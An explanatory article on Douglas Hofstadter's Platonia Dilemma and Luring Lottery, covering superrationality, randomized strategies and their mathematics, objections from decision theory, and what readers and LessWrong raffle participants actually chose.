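# Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma and Luring Lottery

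## What are the two games, and what is superrationality?

The Platonia Dilemma and the Luring Lottery are two games that the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, "The calculus of cooperation is tested through a lottery". In both, a large prize shrinks or disappears if too many people try for it, and the players cannot, in practice, consult one another. Hofstadter thought they could still reach a good result by reasoning alone, provided that each took into account that the others were reasoning in the same way. He named this kind of thinking superrationality. He reprinted the column with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) under its better-known title, "Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery".

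The Platonia Dilemma begins with an imaginary letter from S. N. Platonia, an Oklahoma oil trillionaire who has picked twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram bearing only the sender's name to Platonia's institute within 48 hours. (Some later retellings move the deadline to noon the next day.) If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Sending a telegram costs nothing, because the players may reverse the charges. No player knows who the other nineteen are, and Platonia will cancel the offer after detecting any attempt to identify or contact them. The winner must also agree in writing never to share the money with another participant. Without that condition, the players might not much mind which of them won.

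The Platonia Dilemma and its billion-dollar prize were hypothetical, but readers could actually play the Luring Lottery, which Hofstadter announced at the end of the same column. Anyone could enter by sending the magazine a postcard with a name, an address and a positive integer, to arrive by midnight on June 30, 1983. The integer was the number of entries the sender wished to make, with no upper limit, so a person who wrote 100 had a hundred times the chance of a person who wrote 1. The prize was $1,000,000/T, where T is the total number of entries from everybody, so each additional entry made the prize smaller. A lone entrant who wrote 1 would have won the full million. If one person had written 1 and another 99, they would have been competing for $10,000. Ten thousand people with one entry each would have been competing for $100.

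### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Hofstadter thought up Platonia's offer while trying to better understand an older puzzle, the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discovered at the RAND Corporation in 1950. He had presented it to his readers the month before as a secret trade. Two strangers agree to leave bags for each other in a forest, one with money and one with goods, and they will never deal with each other again. As Hofstadter explained in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), each can work out that it is better to leave an empty bag. If the other bag is full, the cheat gets something for nothing, and if it is empty, the cheat loses nothing. In the June column he gave the same game dollar payoffs. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do.

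| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get $3, the other $3 | You get $0, the other $5 |
| **You defect** | You get $5, the other $0 | You get $1, the other $1 |

Defecting earns $5 against a cooperator, where cooperating would earn $3, and $1 against a defector, where cooperating would earn nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also covers weak dominance. An action is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. Sending a telegram to Platonia is weakly dominant because it wins a billion dollars if none of the other nineteen players sends one, and if any of them does, a player gets nothing whether or not they send one.

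A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could switch and collect $5 instead of $3. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that defecting is the cautious choice, because a defector is sure of at least the payoff for mutual defection, while a cooperator may get nothing. Allowing mixed strategies, in which a player sets the probability of each action, doesn't change the equilibrium. Any chance of cooperating lowers a player's expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) if the other player's strategy stays the same.

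So two players who follow the standard advice get $1 each when they could have had $3 each. If they played repeatedly, they could punish defection in later rounds. Hofstadter's May column was mostly about that repeated game, but in June he was interested in players who meet once and have only their reasoning to go on.

### The argument for cooperating

Before writing the column, Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends. Each was to telephone him with one letter, C or D, which would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. The magazine would pay the amounts in the table. If all twenty cooperated, each would earn 19 × $3, or $57. If all defected, each would earn $19. A lone defector would earn $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter asked his friends not to consult anyone, and to aim for as much money as possible for themselves without caring whether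 anyone else got more.

He was hoping for twenty C's. His argument starts from the players' shared position. They all have the same options, payoffs and information, and each will decide by reasoning alone. If reasoning can settle what one of them should do, it settles the matter for all twenty, because an argument that is valid for one is valid for the rest. So they will all send C or all send D. Each player would get $57 if they all sent C and only $19 if they all sent D, so each sends C. A player who cares only about money would reach this conclusion for selfish reasons, without considering kindness or fairness.

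Hofstadter knew that this sounds like magic to many people. Sidney Nagel, one of the twenty players, had lost a night's sleep looking for a justification for cooperating and had not found one. He reasoned that nothing he did would affect the others' choices, so he might as well treat them as fixed, and in that case defecting was best. Hofstadter agreed that no choice influences another, but he compared the players to children doing the same arithmetic problem. If a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13, both will get 39 without any signal passing between them. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it, she will also change her mind about what the boy has written, without imagining that the figures on his paper have changed. In the same way, Hofstadter held, a player who reasons through to cooperating learns something about the other nineteen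 envelopes, even if they are already sealed, without changing what is inside them.

Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, traces the disagreement to what a player assumes when considering a different move. The test for a Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player considers switching. Superrational players assume that if they had reached a different conclusion, the others would have reached it too. They assume this because all the players reason in the same way, not because of any causal link, forwards or backwards in time.

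The arithmetic example makes a good case that people who reason alike will answer alike, but it gives less support for answering C. Twenty players who all accept the dominance argument are also reasoning alike, and they all defect. To conclude that they should cooperate, players have to treat the match between their answers as a reason to choose the answer that is best when everyone gives it, and Nagel would not take that step. Everyone accepts the procedure for division, and nobody needs to know what the boy in California wrote to check the result, whereas people disagree about the procedure for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The logician Bob Wolf objected at an even earlier point. He called the problem a paradox with no rational solution and said that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter wanted to know how he could say "therefore" about a problem to which he thought logic had no answer. Neither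 persuaded the other. In a later postscript in the book, Hofstadter was less sure, and wondered whether his faith in the argument might be like faith in the sentence "This sentence is true", which can consistently be taken as either true or false.

### Superrationality

This argument requires each player to be rational, to be able to rely on the others being rational, to rely on their relying on everyone else being rational, and so on without end. Hofstadter called such a group of reasoners superrational. He admitted that the definition is circular, since it says that superrational thinkers take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. Because of this circularity, they don't have to work through an endless chain of guesses about each other's guesses. Once they see that their situation is symmetric, they can simply ask which action would be best if everyone took it.

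The name "superrationality" dates from 1983, but the reasoning is older. Howard traces it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 without arguing for it strongly, and to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Lawrence Davis.

Later writers have defined superrationality without referring to anyone's psychology. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) begins with symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and swapping the players changes nothing. If all players take the same action in such a game, they all get the same payoff. The superrational outcome is the one with the highest payoff among these uniform outcomes. A game with a finite number of actions always has at least one superrational outcome, though there may be ties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays $3 each and mutual defection pays $1 each, so mutual cooperation is the superrational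 outcome, while mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium.

### What the twenty friends did

Fourteen of them defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. These results support both sides of the argument. Any cooperator would have earned $39 if they alone had switched to D, but if all twenty had cooperated, everyone would have earned $14 more than the defectors did.

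The six C's didn't comfort Hofstadter much either, because some of them came for what he considered the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 from cooperating than with $10 from defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Chris Morgan could not resolve the paradox and flipped a coin, which came up for cooperation. None of the cooperators Hofstadter quotes gave Hofstadter's own argument. Scott Buresh came nearest to it of all the friends, but he defected. Buresh assumed that everyone else was thinking the same things he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then worked out his best move against such a group as though his own decision were independent of theirs. Hofstadter points out that this kind of calculation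 favours D however many cooperators one assumes.

This was arguably a poor test of superrational players. In his letter, Hofstadter told the twenty that they were all very bright, but not that everybody in the game was rational and would decide by reasoning alone. He later wished he had added a paragraph saying so, though it might not have changed much. Several friends heard his whole argument afterwards, granted that there was something in it, and still defended defection. The logician Raymond Smullyan, who learned of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Hofstadter, insisted that he would defect in a single round even against his own clone.

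### Why the Platonia Dilemma is harder

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the superrational argument selects an option because one of the two uniform outcomes is plainly better than the other. The same argument gives Platonia's twenty players no reason to prefer either option, since nobody wins whether all of them send a telegram or none do. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, calls the two options equally bad if everyone adopts them. Under the definition that Tohmé and Viglizzo use, both outcomes count as superrational because they tie for best, with a payoff of zero.

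Even the words "cooperate" and "defect" don't quite fit the Platonia Dilemma. In a follow-up column that September, Hofstadter defined a defection as an action that tempts everyone but leaves everyone worse off if all take it than if all refrain. Sending a telegram is tempting, but the twenty people get nothing whether they all send one or all refrain.

The players need to do different things. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and Tohmé and Viglizzo give a simple example in which two players get 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 each if they choose the same one. The Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which the players differ. Superrational players who can't randomize always choose the same action, so they get 0. In the Platonia Dilemma, it would likewise be a Nash equilibrium for one player to send a telegram and the other nineteen to abstain, because the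 sender gets the billion and a second telegram would only forfeit it. There are twenty such equilibria, one for each possible winner, but nothing in the players' situation singles out any of them, and any reasoning that led one player to send a telegram would lead the other nineteen to send one too.

Hofstadter's solution was for the players to reason their way to the same mixed strategy, then roll dice so that they could act differently. Randomizing would gain them nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which is highest when *p* is 1 and both are certain to cooperate. Platonia's players need to randomize because a shared probability of either 0 or 1 leaves them with nothing.

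## How should a superrational player randomize, and why is it tempting not to?

### The best die for the Platonia Dilemma

If each of *n* players independently sends a telegram with probability *p*, a given player wins with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that they send one and the other *n* − 1 players don't. When *p* is small, the player will probably not send a telegram, and when it is large, somebody else probably will too. The derivative, (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²(1 − *np*), is positive when *p* is below 1/*n* and negative when it is above, so the chance of winning peaks at *p* = 1/*n*. Hofstadter therefore recommended that each of Platonia's twenty players roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular face comes up.

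If they all do this, there is a 37.7% chance that exactly one telegram arrives and someone wins the billion. There is a 35.8% chance that none arrives and a 26.4% chance that two or more do. Each player has a 1.9% chance of winning and an expected payoff of about $18.9 million. The chance of a winner would fall to 27% with ten-sided dice and to about 1 in 52,000 with coin flips.

The chance that somebody wins hardly depends on the size of the group. It is 50% for two players and falls towards 1/e, or about 36.8%, as *n* grows. A million players with million-sided dice would be almost as likely to produce a winner as Platonia's twenty, though each would have a tiny chance of winning.

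### The best die for the Luring Lottery

Players in the Luring Lottery also choose how many entries to make, but superrational players can ignore every number above 1. Suppose they all use a strategy that sometimes picks larger numbers. Since they share a strategy, each can expect an equal share of the magazine's average payout. If they instead write 1 whenever they would have written a larger number, the same people enter and the magazine awards a prize in the same cases. But *T*, the total number of entries, is smaller, so the prize is bigger. The players then only have to choose the probability *p* of making a single entry.

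If *k* people enter once each, the prize is $1,000,000/*k*, and if nobody enters, there is no prize. When *n* is large and *p* is small, the probability of exactly *k* entries is very close to e⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!, where *m* = *np* is the expected number of entries. (This is the Poisson approximation.) Multiplying each possible prize by its probability and adding up the results gives

expected prize = $1,000,000 × e⁻ᵐ × (*m* + *m*²/(2 × 2!) + *m*³/(3 × 3!) + …).

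The lottery's expected prize is highest when *m*, the average number of entries, is almost exactly 1.5. Platonia's players aim for an average of one telegram because nobody wins if a second one arrives. In the lottery, a second entry only halves the prize, so it is worth risking a few extra entries to reduce the chance that nobody enters.

In his September column, Hofstadter took *n* to be 10,000, his rough estimate of the number of serious readers, and recommended a die with 6,667 faces, which makes *m* equal to 1.5. He didn't show his working, but his results agree with the formula. There is a 22% chance that nobody enters, each player has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of winning, and the expected prize is about $517,000 (Hofstadter wrote "nearly $520,000"). He also mentioned dice with 3,000 and 20,000 faces as worse choices. The figures in this table come from the formula, with 10,000 players.

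| Faces on the die | Expected number of entries | Chance of no entry | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.3 | 4% | $380,000 |
| 6,667 | 1.5 | 22% | $517,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | $485,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 61% | $346,000 |

Small errors in the number of faces don't matter much. Players who carried over the rule from the Platonia Dilemma and used 10,000 faces would lose only about 6% of the expected prize. Misjudging the number of players can reduce it much more. If only 2,000 people rolled the 6,667-sided die, there would usually be no entry at all, and the expected prize would be about $240,000. If 100,000 people rolled it, there would be about fifteen entries, and the expected prize would be about $72,000. In either case, a die suited to the true number of players would have given an expected prize of about $517,000.

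The letter in the Platonia Dilemma tells the players that there are twenty of them. The Luring Lottery was open to anyone, and Hofstadter published his estimate of 10,000 players only after it closed, so two readers who accepted his whole argument could easily have rolled dice with very different numbers of sides.

### A general definition

Tohmé and Viglizzo extend their definition of superrationality to mixed strategies. A shared mixed strategy is superrationally justifiable if no other shared strategy gives any player a higher expected payoff. For the Platonia Dilemma, they maximize the same expression as above and get a probability of 1/*n*. The two unrandomized outcomes, which tied at zero, no longer count as superrational, because rolling the die has a positive expected payoff.

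Allowing dice doesn't always change the answer. Tohmé and Viglizzo also consider Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to go straight or yield. Both lose 10 if they both go straight, and both get 0 if they both yield. If only one goes straight, that player gets 1 and the other loses 1. If each player goes straight with probability *p*, the gain of 1 and the loss of 1 are equally likely and cancel out, so each expects −10*p*². This is highest when *p* is 0, so both should yield.

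An unrandomized solution can stop being superrational once players can randomize, so Tohmé and Viglizzo prove separately that every symmetric game with finitely many actions has a superrational mixed strategy. Players who all use the same mixed strategy have the same expected payoff, just as they do when they all choose the same action, so there is only one quantity to maximize. That payoff varies continuously with the probabilities, and the possible sets of probabilities form a closed and bounded region, so it must reach a maximum.

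The proof does not apply directly to the Luring Lottery, which is not a finite game because a player may write any positive integer. It does apply once the players have ruled out every number above 1, since that leaves them only two options.

A game can have several superrational strategies that tie for best, and players who choose different ones may do badly. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore guarantee a superrational result only when exactly one strategy is best. Players can sometimes break a tie with shared labels. In *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, two copies of the same person who need to make the same choice both pick heads because it comes before tails in the alphabet. Platonia's players don't face such a tie, because only one probability of sending a telegram maximizes their chance of winning.

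In more complicated games, players with limited time might not be able to find the best strategy, even if they agree on what they are looking for. Istrate, who also gets 1/*n* for the Platonia Dilemma and calls it a mixed Kantian equilibrium, shows that finding such an equilibrium is NP-hard in general, even for two players. No known method solves every such game efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

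Fourny's "Hofstadter equilibrium" is what Tohmé and Viglizzo call a superrational outcome, but its definition covers only unrandomized choices. Fourny uses payoffs only to rank outcomes, so a payoff of 1,000 ranks above 1 just as 2 does, whereas expected payoffs depend on the actual amounts. In the Platonia Dilemma, the definition selects the two outcomes in which everyone or no one sends a telegram, and it doesn't cover rolling a die to decide.

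*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to non-symmetric games, but it explicitly excludes randomization and assumes that no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. It suggests removing ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs. In the Platonia Dilemma, that would only produce an arbitrary preference between two ways of winning nothing. One could instead treat each probability of sending as a separate choice and rank these choices by expected payoff. The definition of superrationality would then select 1/20, but the ranking would depend on the sizes of the payoffs, which Fourny leaves out.

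### What a player gains by not rolling

The superrational strategy is best if everyone uses it, but it is not a Nash equilibrium in either game. The calculations that follow are based on the games' rules and are not Hofstadter's.

If the other nineteen players in the Platonia Dilemma roll their dice, a player who sends a telegram without rolling wins whenever none of them sends one. The probability of that is 37.7%, twenty times the 1.9% that the player would get by rolling. Somebody wins with exactly the same 37.7% probability when all twenty roll, so skipping the roll doesn't change the chance that the prize is awarded, but it leaves the other players no chance of winning it.

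The same temptation exists at any shared probability below 1, because there is always some chance that everyone else abstains. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore for all twenty to send telegrams and get nothing. Tohmé and Viglizzo find many other equilibria, in which the players use different strategies from one another. Any set of strategies in which at least one player is certain to send is an equilibrium, because nobody else can then gain by switching.

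The temptation depends on Platonia's ban on sharing the money. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that the best shared strategy in a symmetric game is a Nash equilibrium if all players always receive the same payoff. Platonia would be such a game if the twenty players split the billion equally. When the other nineteen roll, the probability that exactly one telegram arrives is 37.7% whether or not the last player sends one, so a player who shared the prize would gain nothing by ignoring the dice.

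In the Luring Lottery, a player who rolls the 6,667-sided die along with 9,999 others has an expected payoff of about $52. If one player instead submits a single entry without rolling, and *k* of the others enter, that player has one chance in *k* + 1 of winning $1,000,000/(*k* + 1). Averaged over the likely values of *k*, the entry is worth about $345,000. Writing 2 on the postcard would reduce that to about $231,000, so extra entries don't help against people who follow Hofstadter's advice.

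Larger numbers become attractive when other people are likely to enter. Suppose a player knows *S*, the total of everyone else's entries. Making *x* entries gives the player a chance of *x*/(*x* + *S*) at a prize of $1,000,000/(*x* + *S*), so the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × *x*/(*x* + *S*)². For any *S* above zero, this is highest when *x* = *S*, so the player does best by matching everyone else's entries combined.

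Two players can each account for half of all the entries by writing the same number, and any such pair of numbers is an equilibrium. With three or more players, the lottery has no Nash equilibrium in unrandomized choices. The players can't each account for half of the entries, and if nobody enters, anyone could gain by writing 1. If three players each write 1, each expects about $111,000, but any of them could raise that to $125,000 by writing 2. If they all write 2, each would do better with 4, and so on without limit.

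### Why obey a bad roll?

Hofstadter reported that many people objected to his solution of the Platonia Dilemma. They asked why a player who loses the die roll shouldn't send the telegram anyway, since a player who abstains is certain to win nothing and might as well never have rolled.

He replied that this misunderstands what it means to make a decision, because people who ignore a bad roll never decided to abide by the die. For readers who doubted their willpower, he imagined a button marked R, for "Roll". It would be a third button alongside the two that David Policansky, one of his twenty friends, had used to describe the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pressing it would roll a die and immediately send or withhold the player's name, with no chance to intervene. Hofstadter thought that ordinary people might find the button useful but that superrational players could do without it.

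His reply works against the simplest version of the objection. A player who will send a telegram no matter what they roll is not randomizing, and if all twenty players do this, nobody wins.

But a player with a bad roll could instead ask Hofstadter's question again, this time about what everyone with a bad roll should do. Suppose they all now send with a new probability *q*, while players with a good roll send as planned. A player with a bad roll then wins with probability *q*(1 − *q*)¹⁹ × (19/20)¹⁹. This is highest when *q* is 1/20, which gives the player about a 0.7% chance of winning, compared with zero for giving up. So by the same reasoning that led to the first roll, the player should roll again.

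If everyone follows this advice, the chance that somebody wins falls from 37.7% to 27.8%. Those who fail again have the same reason to roll a third time, and if they never stop, all twenty eventually send telegrams. To avoid this, the players have to judge the whole plan by each player's chance of winning before the first roll, which is 1.9% with one roll and only 1.4% if a second is allowed. Hofstadter assumes that this is the right time to judge it, and his point about the meaning of "decision" doesn't justify the assumption.

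Updateless decision theory, discussed mainly on the forum LessWrong, has an explicit rule for this. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains that the theory's later version chooses the policy with the best expected result at the start, then follows it even in situations where that means losing. In one standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $10. On heads, it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on tails. Someone who has just seen tails can only lose by paying, but people disposed to pay gain $45 on average. A player who rolls badly is in a similar position, although Platonia has no predictor and the benefit of obeying the die depends on the other players reasoning the same way.

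Philosophers call sticking to a plan for this sort of reason resolute choice, and they disagree about whether it is rational. Gustafsson (2022) devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to opposing it. Second thoughts are also harder to dismiss in some other cases. In a puzzle from *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, twenty people draw balls from an urn that is equally likely to contain eighteen green balls and two red ones or the reverse. They can agree beforehand that those with green balls should refuse a certain bet, because accepting it would lose money on average. But anyone who then draws a green ball has learned that the urn is probably mostly green, which makes the bet look better. Platonia's players learn nothing comparable, because a bad roll carries no information about the other nineteen dice.

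The R button would prevent second thoughts of either kind, but it would not remove the temptation before the roll. A player who believes that the other nineteen will press R, and that their choices are independent of his own, can win 37.7% of the time by pressing "Send" instead. The same difficulty arises in Tohmé and Viglizzo's account of superrational beliefs, where players who are certain that everyone else is like them and will use the superrational strategy might still do something different. To get the superrational result, Tohmé and Viglizzo have to add the condition that the players actually use that strategy themselves. Similarly, the button can help only players who have already accepted Hofstadter's argument and are afraid of losing their nerve.

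## What did readers send in, and what does that show?

Hofstadter received more than 2,000 postcards and letters from all over the world. If 10,000 readers had rolled the 6,667-sided die, one or two postcards would probably have arrived, and somebody would have won a large part of the million. In his September column, his last, he listed how many people had written certain numbers, covering 1,439 of the replies. The last two columns of this table give the running total of entries and what the prize would have been if no further postcards had arrived.

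| Number written | Postcards | Running total of entries | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,133 | 1,133 | $883 |
| 2 to 10 | 131 | 1,925 | $519 |
| 100 | 61 | 8,025 | $125 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 54,025 | $18.51 |
| 1 million | 33 | 33,054,025 | 3 cents |
| 1 billion | 11 | about 11 billion | a hundredth of a cent |
| 602,300,000,000,000,000,000,000 (Avogadro's number) | 1 | about 6 × 10²³ | practically nothing |
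| A googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) | 9 | about 9 googols | practically nothing |
| A googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros) | 14 | about 14 googolplexes | practically nothing |

Most of the people on the list wrote 1. If nobody else had entered, they would have been competing for $883, and each could have expected to win about 78 cents on average. The 46 people who wrote 1,000 were enough to bring the prize below $20, and the 33 who wrote a million brought it down to 3 cents. A single postcard with a million on it would have cut the prize to less than a dollar, whatever the other readers did.

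Dozens of readers tried to name a number larger than a googolplex. Some filled the whole postcard with tiny 9s, and others wrote rows of exclamation points, which stand for factorials of factorials. A handful realized that any repeated pattern wastes space, so they packed their cards with definitions built on earlier definitions, then applied the most powerful one to a small number such as 9. Some of these entries used such advanced ideas from logic and set theory that Hofstadter couldn't work out which number was the largest, and he doubted that anyone could.

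This meant he couldn't name a winner either. The lottery was supposed to be a weighted draw, but when one number is vastly larger than all the others combined, its sender is practically certain to win. The draw had become a contest to name the largest number, and the prize was worth nothing.

The contest reminded Hofstadter of the nuclear arms race, in which two sides build arsenals so huge that not even experts can say which is larger, and everyone is worse off. The comparison fits the escalation, but countries also arm themselves because they fear what a better-armed rival might do to them. Readers had nothing to fear from someone who sent in a bigger number, and they could safely stay out of the lottery.

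Hofstadter wrote that he was somewhat amused by the result, but also disturbed and disappointed. It was "precisely what I had expected", he said, and that expectation was one reason he had been so sure the lottery would be no risk for the magazine.

### Were the people who wrote 1 cooperating?

Many of the people who made a single entry congratulated themselves on cooperating. Hofstadter replied, "Hogwash!" In his view, the real cooperators had worked out the right number of faces for the die, used a table of random numbers or something equivalent, and then probably sent nothing. He was only a little kinder to people who stayed out without rolling, calling them well-meaning but lazy, like someone who gives money to a political cause and doesn't want to hear about it again.

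To work out the right die, Hofstadter first had to estimate how many people were playing. *Scientific American* had a circulation of about a million. He supposed that 100,000 readers had done more than glance at his June column and that perhaps one in ten of those had read it carefully and thought seriously about it, which made 10,000 players. Both the 100,000 and the one in ten are guesses. If all the replies came from those 10,000 people, more than a fifth of them must have sent something in. That seems high for a magazine contest, so the true number of players may well have been larger.

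If all 10,000 had written 1, each would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $100, an expected gain of one cent, compared with about $52 with the die. So the people who wrote 1 were not using the best shared strategy.

It is less clear that the readers who wrote 1 were defecting. Everyone writing 1 is much worse than everyone rolling the die, but slightly better than nobody entering. Hofstadter's verdict therefore depends on comparing writing 1 with rolling the die rather than with staying out.

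Writing 1 is also the best choice for a group of players who don't think of randomizing. If *n* people all write the same number *x*, each can expect $1,000,000/(*n*²*x*), which is highest when *x* is 1. A reader could have reached this conclusion by the same argument Hofstadter had used for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He had explained the use of dice in the June column, but only for the Platonia Dilemma, so readers had to work out for themselves that dice were needed in the lottery too. In the September column, he described the lottery as having a continuum of choices, with different degrees of cooperation. On that scale, the 1,133 people who wrote 1 were much more cooperative than those who wrote a googolplex.

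Hofstadter thought it barely conceivable that one of the 1s came from a superrational player who had rolled the right face. For an even chance of this, about 4,600 people would each have had to roll a 6,667-sided die.

### How good a test was it?

We can't tell from the postcards how many readers were superrational, because almost all superrational readers would have sent nothing. If 8,000 of the 10,000 had rolled the die, they would have added about one postcard to the pile, and the googolplexes would still have been in it. A few people wrote in to say that they had rolled the die and lost, so they weren't entering, but nobody knows how many others did the same without mentioning it.

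At least one reader seems to have done that. Hal Finney, an American software developer who later received the first Bitcoin transaction, recalled his attempt in *Superrationality* (2006), a message to the Extropy chat mailing list. He had worked out that with *N* participants he should enter once with probability 1/*N*. He guessed that *N* was about 100,000, made up a five-digit number, opened a book of random numbers with his eyes closed and put his finger on the page. The numbers didn't match, so he didn't enter. He does not mention telling the magazine.

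Finney was writing 23 years later and got some things wrong. He placed the contest in the 1970s and thought the person with the largest number would win. He also wasn't sure that 1/*N*, the rule for the Platonia Dilemma, was the right probability. But his account of what he did is specific and plausible. His estimate of *N* was ten times Hofstadter's. If there really were 10,000 players and they had all used his odds, the chance of anybody entering would have been only about 10%.

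Although Finney had rolled, he rejected superrationality in the same message, mostly because Hofstadter had failed to persuade his own friends and because no experts were using the idea more than twenty years later. He put less weight on his own counterargument, that rational players will indeed all do the same thing, but they will all defect.

The large numbers are also poor evidence about how people behave when they want money. Someone who writes *x* can never win more than $1,000,000/*x*, even if nobody else enters, so writing a million could win at most a dollar, and writing a googol could win less than a cent. Writing 1,000 made more sense, because a player does best by matching the total of everyone else's entries. If the only other entrants had been the 1,133 people who wrote 1, an entry of 1,133 would have been worth about $221 on average. The 107 people who wrote 100 or 1,000 may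 have been trying to do something like this. The 68 on the list who wrote a million or more were either not thinking about the prize or had not worked out how much their own number would shrink it.

Many of them probably just wanted to win. Hofstadter reports that many of the people who sent numbers such as a googolplex told him they were pretty sure they would. Others may have enjoyed the mathematics or the joke. His announcement had somewhat encouraged this by inviting multiple entries, calling anyone who sent just one "some poor slob", and wishing the reader good luck but not any other reader. Attentive readers would have noticed the irony, since the same column had just argued for holding back, but the lottery was also open to people who read it less carefully.

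A reader who foresaw all this had no financial reason to hold back. Once somebody has written a googolplex, a reader's expected winnings are practically nothing, whether they roll a die or write an even bigger number. Hofstadter expected the prize to collapse, and some of his readers must have done so too. The prize could survive only if every one of several thousand strangers resisted writing a large number. The entries show that not all of them did, which is a much weaker result than showing that people in general can't reason superrationally.

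The replies are better evidence for another of Hofstadter's claims, that people in a crowd wrongly think their ideas are unique. He suspected that nearly everyone who wrote a number above a million thought nobody else would. Fourteen people independently chose a googolplex, and nine chose a googol. He had relied on the same kind of similarity in how people think in June. When the first seven of his twenty friends split five to two for defecting, he argued that one could extrapolate to about fourteen to six, which was the final result.

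This kind of resemblance is not enough for superrationality. The fourteen people who wrote a googolplex were alike without knowing it. Superrational players have to recognize that they are alike and choose differently because of it. It is hard to see any sign of that in the postcards, except perhaps in the few letters from people who had rolled dice.

### A raffle on LessWrong

Thirty years later, members of LessWrong played a similar game with rules that make the results easier to interpret. The blogger Scott Alexander, then posting as Yvain, ended his *2013 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2013) with a raffle for up to $60 of his own money. Respondents who chose to cooperate got one ticket, and those who chose to defect got four. The prize was $60 multiplied by the share of respondents who cooperated, so the winner would have got nothing if everyone had defected.

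In the raffle, the superrational answer is to cooperate without rolling dice, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If all *n* respondents cooperate with the same probability *p*, they have equal chances of winning and the expected prize is $60 × *p*. Each can therefore expect $60 × *p*/*n*, which is highest when *p* is 1. A cooperator in the raffle still has a chance of winning, unlike someone who stays out of the Luring Lottery.

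Of the 1,389 people who answered the question, 995 (71.6%) cooperated and 394 defected, which made the prize $42.96. Each cooperator's ticket was worth about 1.7 cents, and each defector's four tickets were worth about 6.7 cents. If everyone had cooperated, each respondent could have expected 4.3 cents. The defectors therefore did better than they would have under universal cooperation, which was not true of Hofstadter's fourteen friends who defected.

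The share of cooperators was more than twice as high as among Hofstadter's twenty friends. This might be partly because superrationality and related ideas were popular on LessWrong. But cooperating also cost a respondent only about five cents in expected winnings, while it cost each of Hofstadter's cooperators $24. The rules also limited the damage any one person could do. Each defector lowered the prize by about four cents, so most of it remained after 394 defections, whereas one reader of *Scientific American* could wipe out a million-dollar prize with a postcard.

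Some respondents explained their choices in the comments under the survey. Salivanth came close to Hofstadter's argument, reasoning that if he decided to exploit everyone else's cooperation, other people about as rational as he was would probably decide the same. Tyrrell McAllister cooperated to help Alexander, thinking that a larger prize would attract more people to the survey, and expected others who reasoned similarly to cooperate too. Other cooperators said that cooperating just felt right, or that they wanted LessWrong to have a reputation for cooperation.

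The defectors' reasons were just as varied. One person defected to save money for a charity that he wrongly believed was paying for the prize. He regretted his choice after Alexander explained that the money was his own, but could no longer change it. Another didn't care whether the money stayed with Alexander or went to a random stranger, but preferred to have it himself. A third, who usually argued for cooperation, thought it would be fun to do the opposite for once. These people volunteered their reasons, so they may not be typical, but they clearly didn't all have the same goals, and some saw a smaller prize as a good thing.

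This matters because the case for cooperating depends on how many of the other players reason as you do. Suppose some respondents always cooperate, out of habit or kindness, and all the rest think alike and choose the same strategy. If the like-minded group makes up at least three-quarters of respondents, its members do best by all cooperating. If the group is smaller, they can gain by defecting at least some of the time, because they take more from the habitual cooperators than they lose through the smaller prize. One commenter, Oscar Cunningham, looked at the variety of reasons in the thread and concluded, with regret, that cooperating was probably not the best move.

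Respondents were also bad at predicting one another. Alexander added a question asking for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the percentage of cooperators, but only 346 of the 647 usable ranges contained it. People who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate themselves. This could be because they treated their own decision as evidence about everybody else's, or because they were willing to cooperate as long as others did.

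The winner of the raffle had used a random number to choose between cooperating and defecting. Before the draw, they had recommended cooperating with 80% probability, because the defectors as a group would then hold as many tickets as the cooperators. Other commenters pointed out that this was a mistake, because each defector would still be four times as likely to win as each cooperator. By then, the winner had already generated a high number and defected. They later admitted that they couldn't remember deciding in advance that a high number meant defecting.

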